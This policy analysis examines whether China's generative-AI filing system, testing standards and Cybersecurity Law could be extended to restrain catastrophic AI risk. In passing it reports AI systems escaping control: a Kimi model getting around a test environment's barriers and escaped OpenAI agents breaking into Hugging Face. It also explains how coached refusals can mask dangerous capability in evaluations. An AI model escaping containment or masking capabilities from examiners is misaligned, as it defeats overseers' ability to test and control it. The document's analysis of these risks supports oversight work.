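# Can China's content-control AI rules be repurposed to restrain catastrophic AI risk?

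## China's AI rules and what restraining catastrophic risk would require

China regulates generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, through binding rules that took effect in 2022 and 2023. Before launching such a service to the Chinese public, a company must file with the authorities, assess the security of its model and let officials test it. The rules mainly control what an AI service may say, especially about politics, "core socialist values" and social stability. Some Chinese scientists and officials now also worry that advanced AI could help someone make a biological weapon, mount cyberattacks on its own or escape human control. The question is whether the content-control system could also be used to reduce these risks.

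Sceptics, including Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and official language, argue that the rules contain little about catastrophic risk. Any model that a company launches legally in China must meet the standards of the CAC, the internet regulator, and violations of core socialist values top the list of risks in those standards. In July 2025, Colville called the belief that China and the West now mean the same thing by AI safety "imagined convergence". ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer of the main testing standard, likewise concludes that the standard is chiefly about political censorship. On this view, checking whether a chatbot gives the approved answer about Taiwan does not show whether it could help someone grow a pathogen.

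The opposing view is that the filing and approval system can be repurposed to restrain catastrophic risk once leaders treat that risk as a security priority. Kodama (2025), in *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, argues that because regulators already make companies filter their training data and test their models against a list of 31 content risks, they can also make them test whether the models help with biological weapons. Sheehan (2023), who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, is more cautious. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* calls China's register of algorithms "regulatory scaffolding", a tool that ministries can reuse in later rules whether or not the information it collects today is useful. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, propose making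 approval of a model depend on tests for dangerous capabilities.

The two camps differ mainly over how much of the existing system could be applied to catastrophic risk. Zhang and colleagues concede that the present measures mostly target content and ordinary security harms, and Colville does not deny that the state has power over its companies. Kodama argues that China's content rules are far more onerous than any Western rule on catastrophic risk, so a regulator that can enforce them can also enforce rules on catastrophic risk. This argument is persuasive about compliance, since a company that must submit one set of test results can submit another. It is less persuasive about judging the results, because the authorities already know which answer about Taiwan they want, while specialists have to run experiments to find out how much a model helps a novice work with a virus.

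### The institutions and the rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), a party-state body that regulates online content, leads the regulation of generative AI. According to Sheehan, it took that lead by bringing its concerns to the party's Central Committee, drafting the rules with help from experts at other ministries' think tanks, and then signing up the other ministries, which gave them a stake and strengthened enforcement. Sheehan thought the CAC's position might weaken once regulation moved beyond online content, for instance to frontier research.

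Two bodies under the CAC do much of the technical work. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes the standards and guidance behind the AI rules, and CNCERT is the national computer emergency response centre. Together they published the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document that lists nearly thirty risks, including catastrophic ones. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would.

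Other ministries hold powers or skills that the CAC lacks. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees an influential research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). It also runs a national vulnerability database, which it used in February 2026 to warn about the open-source AI agent OpenClaw. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, signed the first two sets of AI rules alongside the CAC. Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's intelligence service, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The Ministry of Commerce oversees technology exports. In October 2026, it and the science ministry jointly proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models and AI agents, to the commerce ministry's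 catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026).

The binding rules came in three steps:

- The rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. They grew out of the party's alarm, from 2017 on, at news apps whose feeds an algorithm decides. They also created algorithm filing, a registration duty for algorithms with "public opinion properties" or a capacity for social mobilization. This public-opinion condition still decides which services the system reaches.
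- The rules on deep synthesis, the official term for deepfakes and other synthetic media, took effect in January 2023. Regulators had finished them five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services followed in August 2023. As Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* notes, the final text leaves out research and development and any use that does not face the public.

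Under the Interim Measures, the authorities developed large-model filing, a stricter registration in which they test a public-facing model before launch. Observers have disagreed over whether this is a registration or a licence. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* points out that a licence would let the government decide which models go online and would be the stronger tool against frontier risks.

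### One word for safety and security

Official texts on this subject are hard to interpret because Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. In *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All Anquan Is the Same"), Zhao (赵, 2026), a computer scientist at Wuhan University, distinguishes safety, which concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, from security, which concerns the harm its surroundings may do to the system. Zhao uses a self-driving car to show why the difference matters in practice. The maker might argue that the car copes with every hazard its engineers have identified, but an attacker who slips a false software update past the signature check can defeat that argument. If the review papers label everything an *anquan* problem, the reviewers may recheck the list of hazards and never ask how the maker protects its updates.

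In politics, *anquan* has a broader meaning. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, notes that it can refer to extreme risks from AI, the cybersecurity of models, or "content security", which means keeping out politically sensitive material. The *anquan* evaluations in the first two sets of AI rules were mostly about content security.

The context sometimes shows what *anquan* means. In July 2024 the party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years, called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. The clause appears in a passage on public security, after food and drug safety and biosafety, while a separate section briefly mentions AI-generated content. Sheehan concluded from this placement that the party had large-scale threats to public safety in mind, though the official commentaries didn't make clear which ones.

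The meaning of *anquan* is less clear in the AI commitments that seventeen Chinese companies signed in December 2024, which included a promise to test their models for weaknesses before release. Scott Singer, Sheehan's colleague at Carnegie, saw in them a surprising degree of agreement with Western developers about safeguards. Colville replied that ten of the seventeen companies had helped to draft the content standard, and so probably understood the word in the sense used there. The pledge is consistent with both readings, and only the questions that the companies put to their models in testing could show which is right.

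### Catastrophic risk and the tools for managing it

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes mass casualties or comparable damage. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which matches the top tier of China's disaster-relief plan and the definition in California's AI law, SB 53. Such damage could come from misuse, where a person uses a model to build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon or to attack computer networks. It could also come from loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' intent in ways they cannot reliably stop or correct, in the worst case by acquiring resources and copying itself. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes a minor example of loss of control from August 2026, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot,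 got around the barriers of a British government test environment.

Many Chinese developers publish their models with open weights, which means anyone with enough computing power can download the model's parameters, run it and modify it. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can cut off a dangerous user or withdraw the model, but a developer can't recall weights once they are public. Some people also defend open release on security grounds. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate a break-in after more restricted American models had proved less useful.

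A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause a catastrophe. Testers may quiz the model on hazardous knowledge or give it a long task to carry out as an agent. They may also run a human uplift study, which measures how much better people perform with the model than with the tools they already have.

Developers use such tests in frontier safety policies, which commit them to put safeguards in place, or to stop, if a model reaches stated thresholds of dangerous capability. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one. California and New York have since written the idea into law, and the European Union has put it into a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with its AI Act. Zhang and colleagues admit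 that such a policy works only for dangers that someone has foreseen and can measure, and only if the company sticks to it.

### The six restraint tasks

Any system for limiting dangerous capabilities, in China or elsewhere, has to accomplish six things.

1. It must cover the right models, including those used only inside a company. The duty has to depend on what a model can do, or on a stand-in such as the computing power that went into training it, because a model can do damage without having a single customer. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a case in point: the intruders, according to The Straits Times, were OpenAI agents that had escaped. They were taking part in a test, and a rule that applies only from public launch would have missed them.

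2. It must measure dangerous capabilities. This takes testers who know the field in question and can draw out the best a model is able to do, since a clumsy test makes a dangerous model look harmless. CAICT, the industry ministry's institute, reported in November 2025 on fifteen code-writing models from three Chinese developers and rated two of them high-risk. One of its concerns, Zhang and colleagues relate, was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code out of a model.

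3. It must be able to stop training, use or release. Someone needs the authority to order a halt and has to settle beforehand which test result will trigger it. Promises by companies have proved fragile here. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, and cited collective action problems: a developer that stops alone loses ground to those that carry on. A government can at least bind all its own developers at once, though not their foreign rivals.

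4. It must keep weights from theft or uncontrolled spread. Against thieves this means serious computer security at the developer. Against uncontrolled spread it means a decision before publication, because afterwards there is nothing left to decide. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a danger threshold, and it strengthened the protection of the weights as a precaution.

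5. It must monitor models after launch and respond to incidents. Developers have to watch for suspicious requests, and they need a channel to officials who can act on a warning. California's SB 53 gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. With open weights a good part of this task falls away, as the developer cannot see what other people do with the model on their own machines.

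6. It must give the work expert staff and political priority. When CAC officials first met companies to discuss their algorithm filings, they reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and the companies' representatives fell back on metaphors, as Sheehan recounts. China has since gathered some of its leading specialists in the China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judges these experts to be sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* sees obstacles to turning their ambition into influence.

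### Power, means and will

Whether the Chinese state has the legal power to restrain a developer is a separate question from whether it has the technical means or the will. Writers on this subject often treat the three questions as one, but evidence for one proves little about the others.

The case of Manus shows how easily they are confused. Manus is an AI agent whose makers developed it in China and then moved their headquarters and core staff to Singapore. In December 2025 the American company Meta announced that it would buy the firm for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks, and in April 2026 the state planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. By August Manus was independent again, as Rong (荣, 2026) recounts in *跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球* ("No Escape: China's 'AI Ban' Shakes the World"). The state showed both power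 and will by unwinding a deal of that size with a large foreign company. But the officials were deciding who could own a company, which did not require them to measure what its product could do.

The Chinese government can more easily obtain the legal power to restrain catastrophic AI risk than the practical means to do so. Sheehan and Singer found in October 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind that of the United States. Some practical limits would also remain even if the law were changed. The Ministry of Commerce's draft export controls exempt any technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release. Even if the ministry had written this exemption differently, export licensing could not recall weights that people around the world have already downloaded.

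Of the six tasks, coverage and the authority to stop depend mostly on legal power, which a new rule could supply fairly quickly. Measurement, the protection of weights and monitoring depend more on capacity, which takes years of hiring and practice to build. All six also require political will, since each takes developers' time or money. Chinese policy advisers like to quote an old party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", and Sheehan and Singer judged that Beijing gave development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice.

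There are signs that political will is growing. In April 2025 the Politburo called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #20* counted this call among the most specific statements on AI safety in any high-level Chinese document up to then. But a government that takes the threat from foreign models very seriously may conclude that its own developers should go faster. When Chen Yixin, the state security minister, warned in September 2026 of serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, the models Chen named were American, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

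## What the laws and technical standards cover

China's legislature has not yet passed a law devoted to AI. The duties of a company that launches a chatbot come from the Interim Measures, technical standards that quantify those duties, and older laws such as the Cybersecurity Law. Only one of these texts, a TC260 document from February 2024, mentions biological weapons or AI that copies itself. The national standard that followed it in 2025 omits the passage.

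### Which services the rules reach

Article 2 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) covers anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. It excludes companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model with dangerous knowledge of virology, use it in-house or sell access only abroad, and have no obligations under the Interim Measures. The text also does not mention open weights. It is debatable whether a developer provides a service by putting weights online, since a downloaded file generates nothing until someone runs it.

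Article 4 has five clauses on what a service must respect. Under the first, providers must uphold core socialist values and keep out content that incites subversion or separatism, harms national security or the nation's image, advocates terrorism, or spreads ethnic hatred, obscenity or false information. The other clauses deal with discrimination, fair business, the rights of other people, and the accuracy of what the service produces. Two of the bans come close to addressing catastrophic risk. The ban on advocating terrorism would not obviously cover laboratory instructions for making a nerve agent, because giving instructions is not advocacy. The ban on endangering people's physical or psychological well-being fits better, although it appears in a clause on individual rights, alongside reputation and privacy.

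Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. The first draft, of April 2023, required an assessment before any generative AI service reached the public, but the final text narrowed this to services that meet the public-opinion condition (Library of Congress, 2023).

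The CAC defined that condition in 2018, in rules written for social media rather than chatbots. DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, published them in English as *Translation* (2018). The definition covers forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, live streaming and similar services, and any other service that gives people a channel for their opinions or could incite them to particular activities. A provider must assess such a service before launch, and again if new technology or a marked rise in users changes its influence on opinion. The assessment covers real-name registration, logs of what users post, measures against harmful information, arrangements for helping the police, and the risk of "losing control over social mobilization". The drafters were concerned with crowds, and nothing in the rules addresses what a system is able to do.

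The condition for requiring an assessment depends on how many people a service could reach and mobilise, which is only loosely related to how dangerous it is. A weak chatbot with a hundred million users meets the condition, while a specialised model that helps a few laboratories design proteins may not, even if it is far more useful to someone building a weapon. Officials can also order an assessment by written notice, which gives them some discretion in doubtful cases, but the rules as a whole are still for services that influence the public.

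The Interim Measures give the authorities more oversight of a service once it is running. Under Article 14, a provider that finds users engaged in illegal activity must warn them, restrict them or cut them off, keep the records and report to the authorities. Under Article 19, a provider must explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors and give them technical support. Both duties apply regardless of the kind of danger. An inspector could probably use Article 19 as written to examine a model's knowledge of toxins.

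### The 31 risks and the tests

The numbers are in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It builds on TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document numbered TC260-003. GB/T marks a recommended standard, so departing from it does not in itself break the law. But the standard's introduction ties it to the filing and testing of services that meet the public-opinion condition, so a company that wants to file has little reason to ignore it.

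An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups, which follow the five clauses of Article 4 closely:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, promotion of terrorism | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property, trade secrets | 20 |
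| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Health, reputation, privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unhelpful content in medicine or infrastructure | 20 |

None of the 31 entries covers biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks carried out with a model, or deception or self-replication by an AI system. A regulator could place weapons instructions under harm to health or under the last entry in the first group, "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". But both entries describe the text of an answer and don't measure how much the model adds to what a person could already do.

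The checks begin with the training data. Before collecting from a source, a company must sample it and reject it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means the 29 risks in the first four groups. The company must sample the data again after collection and then filter all of it. To verify the filtering, assessors examine at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand, and at least 96% must be clean. They also run an automated check on at least 10% of the data, of which at least 98% must be clean.

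Kodama counts this filtering among the tools that a regulator could redirect towards biological risk. The threshold would have to be stricter for that purpose, because 96% allows 160 of the 4,000 items to be bad. A few political essays hardly change a model's general output, but a model could learn a good deal from a few papers on making viruses more transmissible.

The company assembles its own questions for testing the finished model. Its main question bank must hold at least 2,000 questions and cover all 31 risks, with monthly updates. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random and judge the model's answers by hand. They then draw at least 1,000 more and check the answers with keywords and classification models, which are programs that sort text into categories. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The 2025 standard applies this threshold to the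 model's output before any further processing, so a company cannot rely on a filter in the finished app to meet it. The keywords come from a separate library of at least 10,000 terms, which the company should update weekly.

Assessors use two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each to test refusals. The first contains questions the model should refuse, with at least 20 on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. The second contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health. Assessors draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of those from the first and at most 5% of those from the second, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive question.

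Under the standard, a model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal and unhealthy content, and it must answer all others. An innocent-sounding question about culturing a virus fits neither category, so on a literal reading, a developer that made its model refuse such questions as a precaution against catastrophic risk would be departing from the standard.

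Most of these figures were already in TC260-003. That older document also required anyone building a service on another company's model to choose one already on file. The 2025 standard does not include this requirement.

### What a 90% pass mark allows

If assessors sample 1,000 answers and the pass mark is 90%, a model can give 100 bad answers and still pass.

Judging a model by its average performance can be reasonable for content control, because the harm from one biased or vulgar answer is usually small and total harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of such answers. A model that gets nine in ten answers right leaves fewer bad ones for the finished service's filters to catch. If a company finds a bad answer later, it can delete it and retrain the model, as Article 14 requires.

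It describes catastrophic misuse poorly, because a malicious user needs only one answer that works and can keep asking. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that fails one time in ten has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts and an 88% chance in twenty. The refusal test is stricter, but a model that answers 5% of the questions it should refuse still has a 64% chance of failing at least once in twenty attempts.

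Even with a pass mark of 99%, a user who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If a model gives no bad answer to 1,000 random questions, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. These rough calculations may understate the risk, because real attackers learn from each refusal, or overstate it, because a real weapon takes many correct answers as well as materials and skill. But they explain why testers of dangerous capabilities look for the best performance an expert can draw out of a model, rather than an average over a list of questions.

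A model could also pass the test while failing every question about a severe risk. If regulators added biological weapons as a thirty-second risk, with the minimum of 20 questions in a bank of 2,000, a random draw of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. A model that gave expert help on all ten could still pass with 99%. To make the procedure useful against such a danger, regulators would need a separate pass mark for each severe risk and testers who try hard to make the model fail.

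The same arithmetic applies to politics. The bank needs only 50 questions on subversion, so a model could get every one of them wrong, lose about 25 answers out of 1,000, and still pass. The CAC seems very unlikely to let such a model go online, so officials presumably look at more than the average when they run their own tests during filing.

### The passage on long-term risks

TC260-003 contained a passage on catastrophic risk. Its fourth chapter, on general provisions, directed providers to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI, to be cautious about AI that may be able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify", and to focus on the danger that people use generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

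This was formally an obligation. The Chinese text of TC260's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024) uses the verb 应 ("shall"), which the document reserves for requirements, rather than 宜 ("should"), which it uses for recommendations. But the obligation had little force in practice. The safety assessment that a company submits with its filing has to cover Chapters 5 to 8, and the passage is in Chapter 4, so no company had to show that it had done anything about these risks. The passage also names no test or threshold, so an assessor would not have known what to check, and a company could comply by being concerned about the risks without acting on them.

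The draft national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), omits TC260-003's warning about long-term risks. It came out on 17 May 2024, less than three months after TC260-003, and its overview deals with cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The final 2025 standard does not restore the warning.

Neither version gives a reason for the omission. The drafters may have wanted only requirements that an assessor can check, or they may have thought that such warnings belonged in the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, which appeared that September. Zhang and colleagues treat the passage as a precedent for adding catastrophic risk to the rules, but describe it as part of a preliminary draft. TC260 had formally released the document, which makes the precedent somewhat stronger than they suggest. However, the drafters then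 knowingly left the passage out of a standard that covers testing in far more detail. The episode shows that TC260 knew of these dangers in early 2024, but gives little reason to think that it was ready to make companies test for them.

### The Cybersecurity Law and its penalties

In October 2025 the legislature added AI to a law of higher rank. Article 20 of the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to support AI research, training data and computing power, to improve ethical norms, and to strengthen "risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision". According to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, some legislators, local governments and members of the public had asked for an article to support innovation and strengthen risk prevention.

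The article is in the chapter on support and promotion. It imposes no duty on developers, and none of the penalty articles refers to it. Its main value for restraining catastrophic risk is that ministries could cite it as a legal basis for more specific rules.

The penalties matter more at present, because Article 21 of the Interim Measures refers violations to the Cybersecurity Law and several others. Where those laws do not cover a violation, regulators can issue warnings and order corrections, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The Cybersecurity Law provides for harsher penalties for content failures than for security failures. Under Article 69, an operator that fails to stop banned information faces a fine of up to RMB 10 million in the most serious cases, and the authorities can close its website or app and revoke its licence. Article 61,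 which covers failures to protect networks and data, also allows fines of up to RMB 10 million but not closure or loss of a licence, so a company that lets a thief copy its model risks only a fine under this law.

It is unclear who can face the highest fine under Article 61. The Library of Congress, in *China* (2026), reads it as applying only to operators of critical infrastructure and puts the maximum for other network operators at RMB 2 million. The article's wording applies the highest fine to both groups, but its only example, the loss of a critical system's main functions, suggests that the fine is meant for infrastructure operators.

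Ten million renminbi is about US$1.4 million, which is small compared with the cost of training a leading model. The two American state laws on frontier AI set similar maximum fines. As Zhang and colleagues note, California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million, and New York's RAISE Act allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. A shutdown is a greater threat to a company than a fine, and the Chinese texts give regulators the strongest power to order one in matters of content.

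### The texts against the six restraint tasks

| Task | What the texts provide | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the right models | Public services that could influence opinion; no trigger based on capability or computing power, and no duty for internal use | Weak |
| Measure dangerous capabilities | Tests for 31 risks in a model's answers; none for what the model can do | Absent |
| Stop training, use or release | Power to suspend or close a public service; no danger threshold, and no power over training | Partial |
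| Protect weights | A general duty to keep network data from theft; nothing on open release | Weak |
| Monitor and respond | Monitoring of inputs, suspension of users, emergency plans and incident reports | Partial |
| Supply experts and priority | Staff to watch the service; a general promise of state risk monitoring | Weak |

Of the existing requirements, those on monitoring are the most useful for restraining catastrophic risk. Under the 2025 standard, a provider must watch continuously for malicious inputs, keep emergency measures ready and reassess its model after important updates. The Cybersecurity Law adds a duty to report incidents that endanger networks, and TC260 has issued separate emergency guidelines for generative AI. A company could use much of what these rules require to catch someone seeking help with a weapon. But the standard currently describes the job of a provider's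 monitoring staff as following national policy and analysing complaints, which requires no knowledge of biology or cyberattacks.

The score for model weights depends on a generous reading. The Cybersecurity Law defines network data broadly enough to include weights, so the duty to prevent theft should apply to them. The 2025 standard also requires companies to separate the environments in which they train and run a model, either by using different machines or logically, for example with separate virtual networks. Neither text identifies the loss of weights as a potential public danger, and a developer that deliberately publishes its weights breaches neither provision.

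These results support the scholars who see content safety as the main concern shared by China's AI rules. Zhang and colleagues' literature review cites the Asia Society's view that the government does not formally rank AI risks but in practice puts information control first. Sheehan found in 2023 that information control was a central goal of all three sets of AI rules, including the generative AI rules then in draft. But he also traced how the rules on recommendation algorithms picked up other aims, such as protecting delivery workers whose schedules are set by algorithms. This suggests that a rule that begins with content can be extended to another concern if that concern has enough backing.

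Zhang and colleagues reply that the pass marks and detailed specifications show regulators' willingness to impose "capability-based AI safety standards". This is partly right, because the standard sets measurable limits that a company has to meet before launch, and few governments have specified sample sizes and pass rates in such detail. But the limits apply to how acceptable a model's answers are. A model capable of explaining how to make a nerve agent could get the same score as one that isn't, provided that both usually refuse to discuss it. The standard is good evidence that regulators will set numerical limits, but it gives little reason to think they can choose the right limits for dangerous capabilities.

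The published rules do not show how strictly officials apply them, which questions officials put to a model, or how often they turn a company away. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown research group that translated the 2025 standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are in such a competitive industry. Officials' practice could be narrower than the rules or much wider. The standard's appendix on testing gives minimum numbers and introduces its requirements for question banks with the words "include but are not limited to", so officials could ask a company for questions about pathogens without changing the standard.

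## How model filing works in practice

When a chatbot can go online depends largely on test accounts, retraining and a wait for official acceptance. Article 17 of the Interim Measures, which covers security assessment and filing, mentions none of these. Outsiders know about them mostly from lawyers, company employees and the short notices in which the CAC announces completed filings.

ChinaTalk published the most detailed account of the filing process in 2024. Its pseudonymous author reviewed Chinese policy documents and legal commentary, and from April to June 2024 spoke with several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through filing. The sources contradicted one another on some points and described a procedure that kept changing. The author found no official information on the questions the authorities ask a model. Matt Sheehan, who holds one of the two competing views of the system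 that the author weighs, commented on a draft. The study is good evidence of the steps companies went through in early 2024, but it can't show how common each experience was.

### From algorithm filing to launch

A company usually starts with algorithm filing. The 2022 rules let it file up to ten working days after a service starts, so the drafters evidently wanted a record of services already running. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) examines the user manual for the online filing system. Companies had to name their training datasets, state whether the algorithm took in biometric or other personal information, and upload a security self-assessment, but they apparently did not have to hand over code. The public sees far less of this information. The social network Weibo, for example, said it ranked trending searches by adding three kinds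 of popularity and multiplying the sum by an "interaction rate coefficient", a formula an outsider could almost have guessed. ChinaTalk's sources agreed that this filing is largely a formality.

For many algorithms the process ends there. A generative model open to the public then goes through the much harder large-model filing. ChinaTalk's sources disagreed about whether the company applies for it or waits for a request from the CAC. They were also unsure which products count as public-facing, and some industry insiders said officials included a few products meant only for business users. One lawyer told ChinaTalk, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

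Sheehan describes the same sequence in a February 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper. After the Interim Measures appeared, officials and companies discussed informally whether each model was safe enough. A draft standard set out specific tests only in October 2023, so CAC officials were holding models back before they had any standard to judge them by.

For large-model filing, the company submits a security self-assessment, its service agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and the questions it used to test the model. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024 that the regulator wanted 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer. *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes the report. The standard's written minimums are 2,000 and 500, so officials were asking for at least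 ten times as many.

The company also opens test accounts so that the provincial cyberspace authorities can question the model before launch. Some of ChinaTalk's sources said that these offices run their own tests, while others said that they only forward the documents to the CAC in Beijing. Practice may differ between provinces. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that a special CAC team had carried out its audit in the company's conference room. According to the same article, which Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes at length, officials ask the models batches of questions, many of them about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. They also examine training data and safety processes, according to The Decoder's summary of the article, *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*.

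If the answers don't satisfy the officials, the company retrains the model and tries again, sometimes several times. The Hangzhou company failed its first test without learning exactly why, asked other companies for advice and passed the second time. The process took months. "It takes a bit of guessing and adjusting," the employee said. TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* relays a Wall Street Journal report that some companies now pay agencies to prepare their chatbots for the official test.

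Coaching does little harm to content control, because a chatbot that has learned the approved answers is roughly what the regulator wants. But it would be a serious problem in a test for dangerous capabilities, because a model trained to refuse the examiners' questions still has the knowledge in its weights. To find out what the model can do, officials would need questions the company had not seen and a version of the model without the trained refusals.

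Once officials accept the filing, the provincial office announces it, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) later includes it in a national notice. The CAC published two of these notices between April and August 2024 and now issues one about every two months. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the notice for September and October, requires apps to display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number.

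ChinaTalk found that officials stay in touch with providers after launch, much as they do with social media platforms. They have since become more active. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against abuses in AI applications, and failure to file or register was a priority of the first phase. In that phase officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to *企业AI备案了吗？* ("Has Your Company Filed Its AI?") by Zhu and Lü (朱、吕, 2026), two lawyers at Jincheng Tongda. The figure covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't show how many of the products were unfiled. In June the CAC also opened a platform for public complaints about AI, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

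### The number of approvals

By August 2024, 190 models had completed large-model filing. By 31 October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China counted 1,245 services. Apps that call a model already on file need only a simpler registration with the local office, and the administration counts them separately. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) report the official totals for dates in between.

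| Date | Services filed | Apps registered locally | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | – | ChinaTalk |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 | Zhu and Lü |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 | TMTPost |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | Yicai |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

The total number of filings rose by about 37 a month in 2025, 30 a month from January to April 2026, and 63 a month from May to October. The campaign against unfiled services may have caused the jump, although faster processing could also explain it. The CAC counts services, many of which have little bearing on catastrophic risk, so the total shows how busy the system is rather than how many powerful models officials have examined.

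These figures also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the government publishes only successful filings. If 200 companies each failed once before passing and another 100 gave up, the CAC would announce 200 approvals, the same number as if 200 had applied and all passed at the first attempt. One of ChinaTalk's lawyers doubted that a company can "fail" at all, since it can always adjust the model and try again, though some may be stuck in that cycle for a long time.

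Estimates of the total number of models don't show how strict the filing process is. According to ChinaTalk, the news outlet 36Kr put the total at 305 in May 2024, of which about 45% had completed filing. But 60 of the 305 came from academic research institutions that may never have planned a public service. If none of those 60 had completed filing, the share among the others was about 56%, and it is unclear how many of the rest had applied. A useful measure of strictness would be the number of rounds and months each applicant needed, including those still waiting.

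### Licence or registration

Two scholars drew nearly opposite conclusions about this system. Sheehan wrote in the Carnegie Endowment paper that regulators had begun to treat registration "more like a licensing regime", because they withheld acceptance until a model's safety and security satisfied them. Registration in China, which covers things from construction projects to the colours of cars, normally requires only basic information. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar who interviewed lawyers and other legal scholars in December 2023, reported that many AI companies no longer needed a licence before launch and only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices.

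In July 2026, Apple's AI service completed filing for iPhones in China. News reports described this both as registration (Sellers, 2026, *Apple Intelligence has been registered for use in China*) and as approval (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*).

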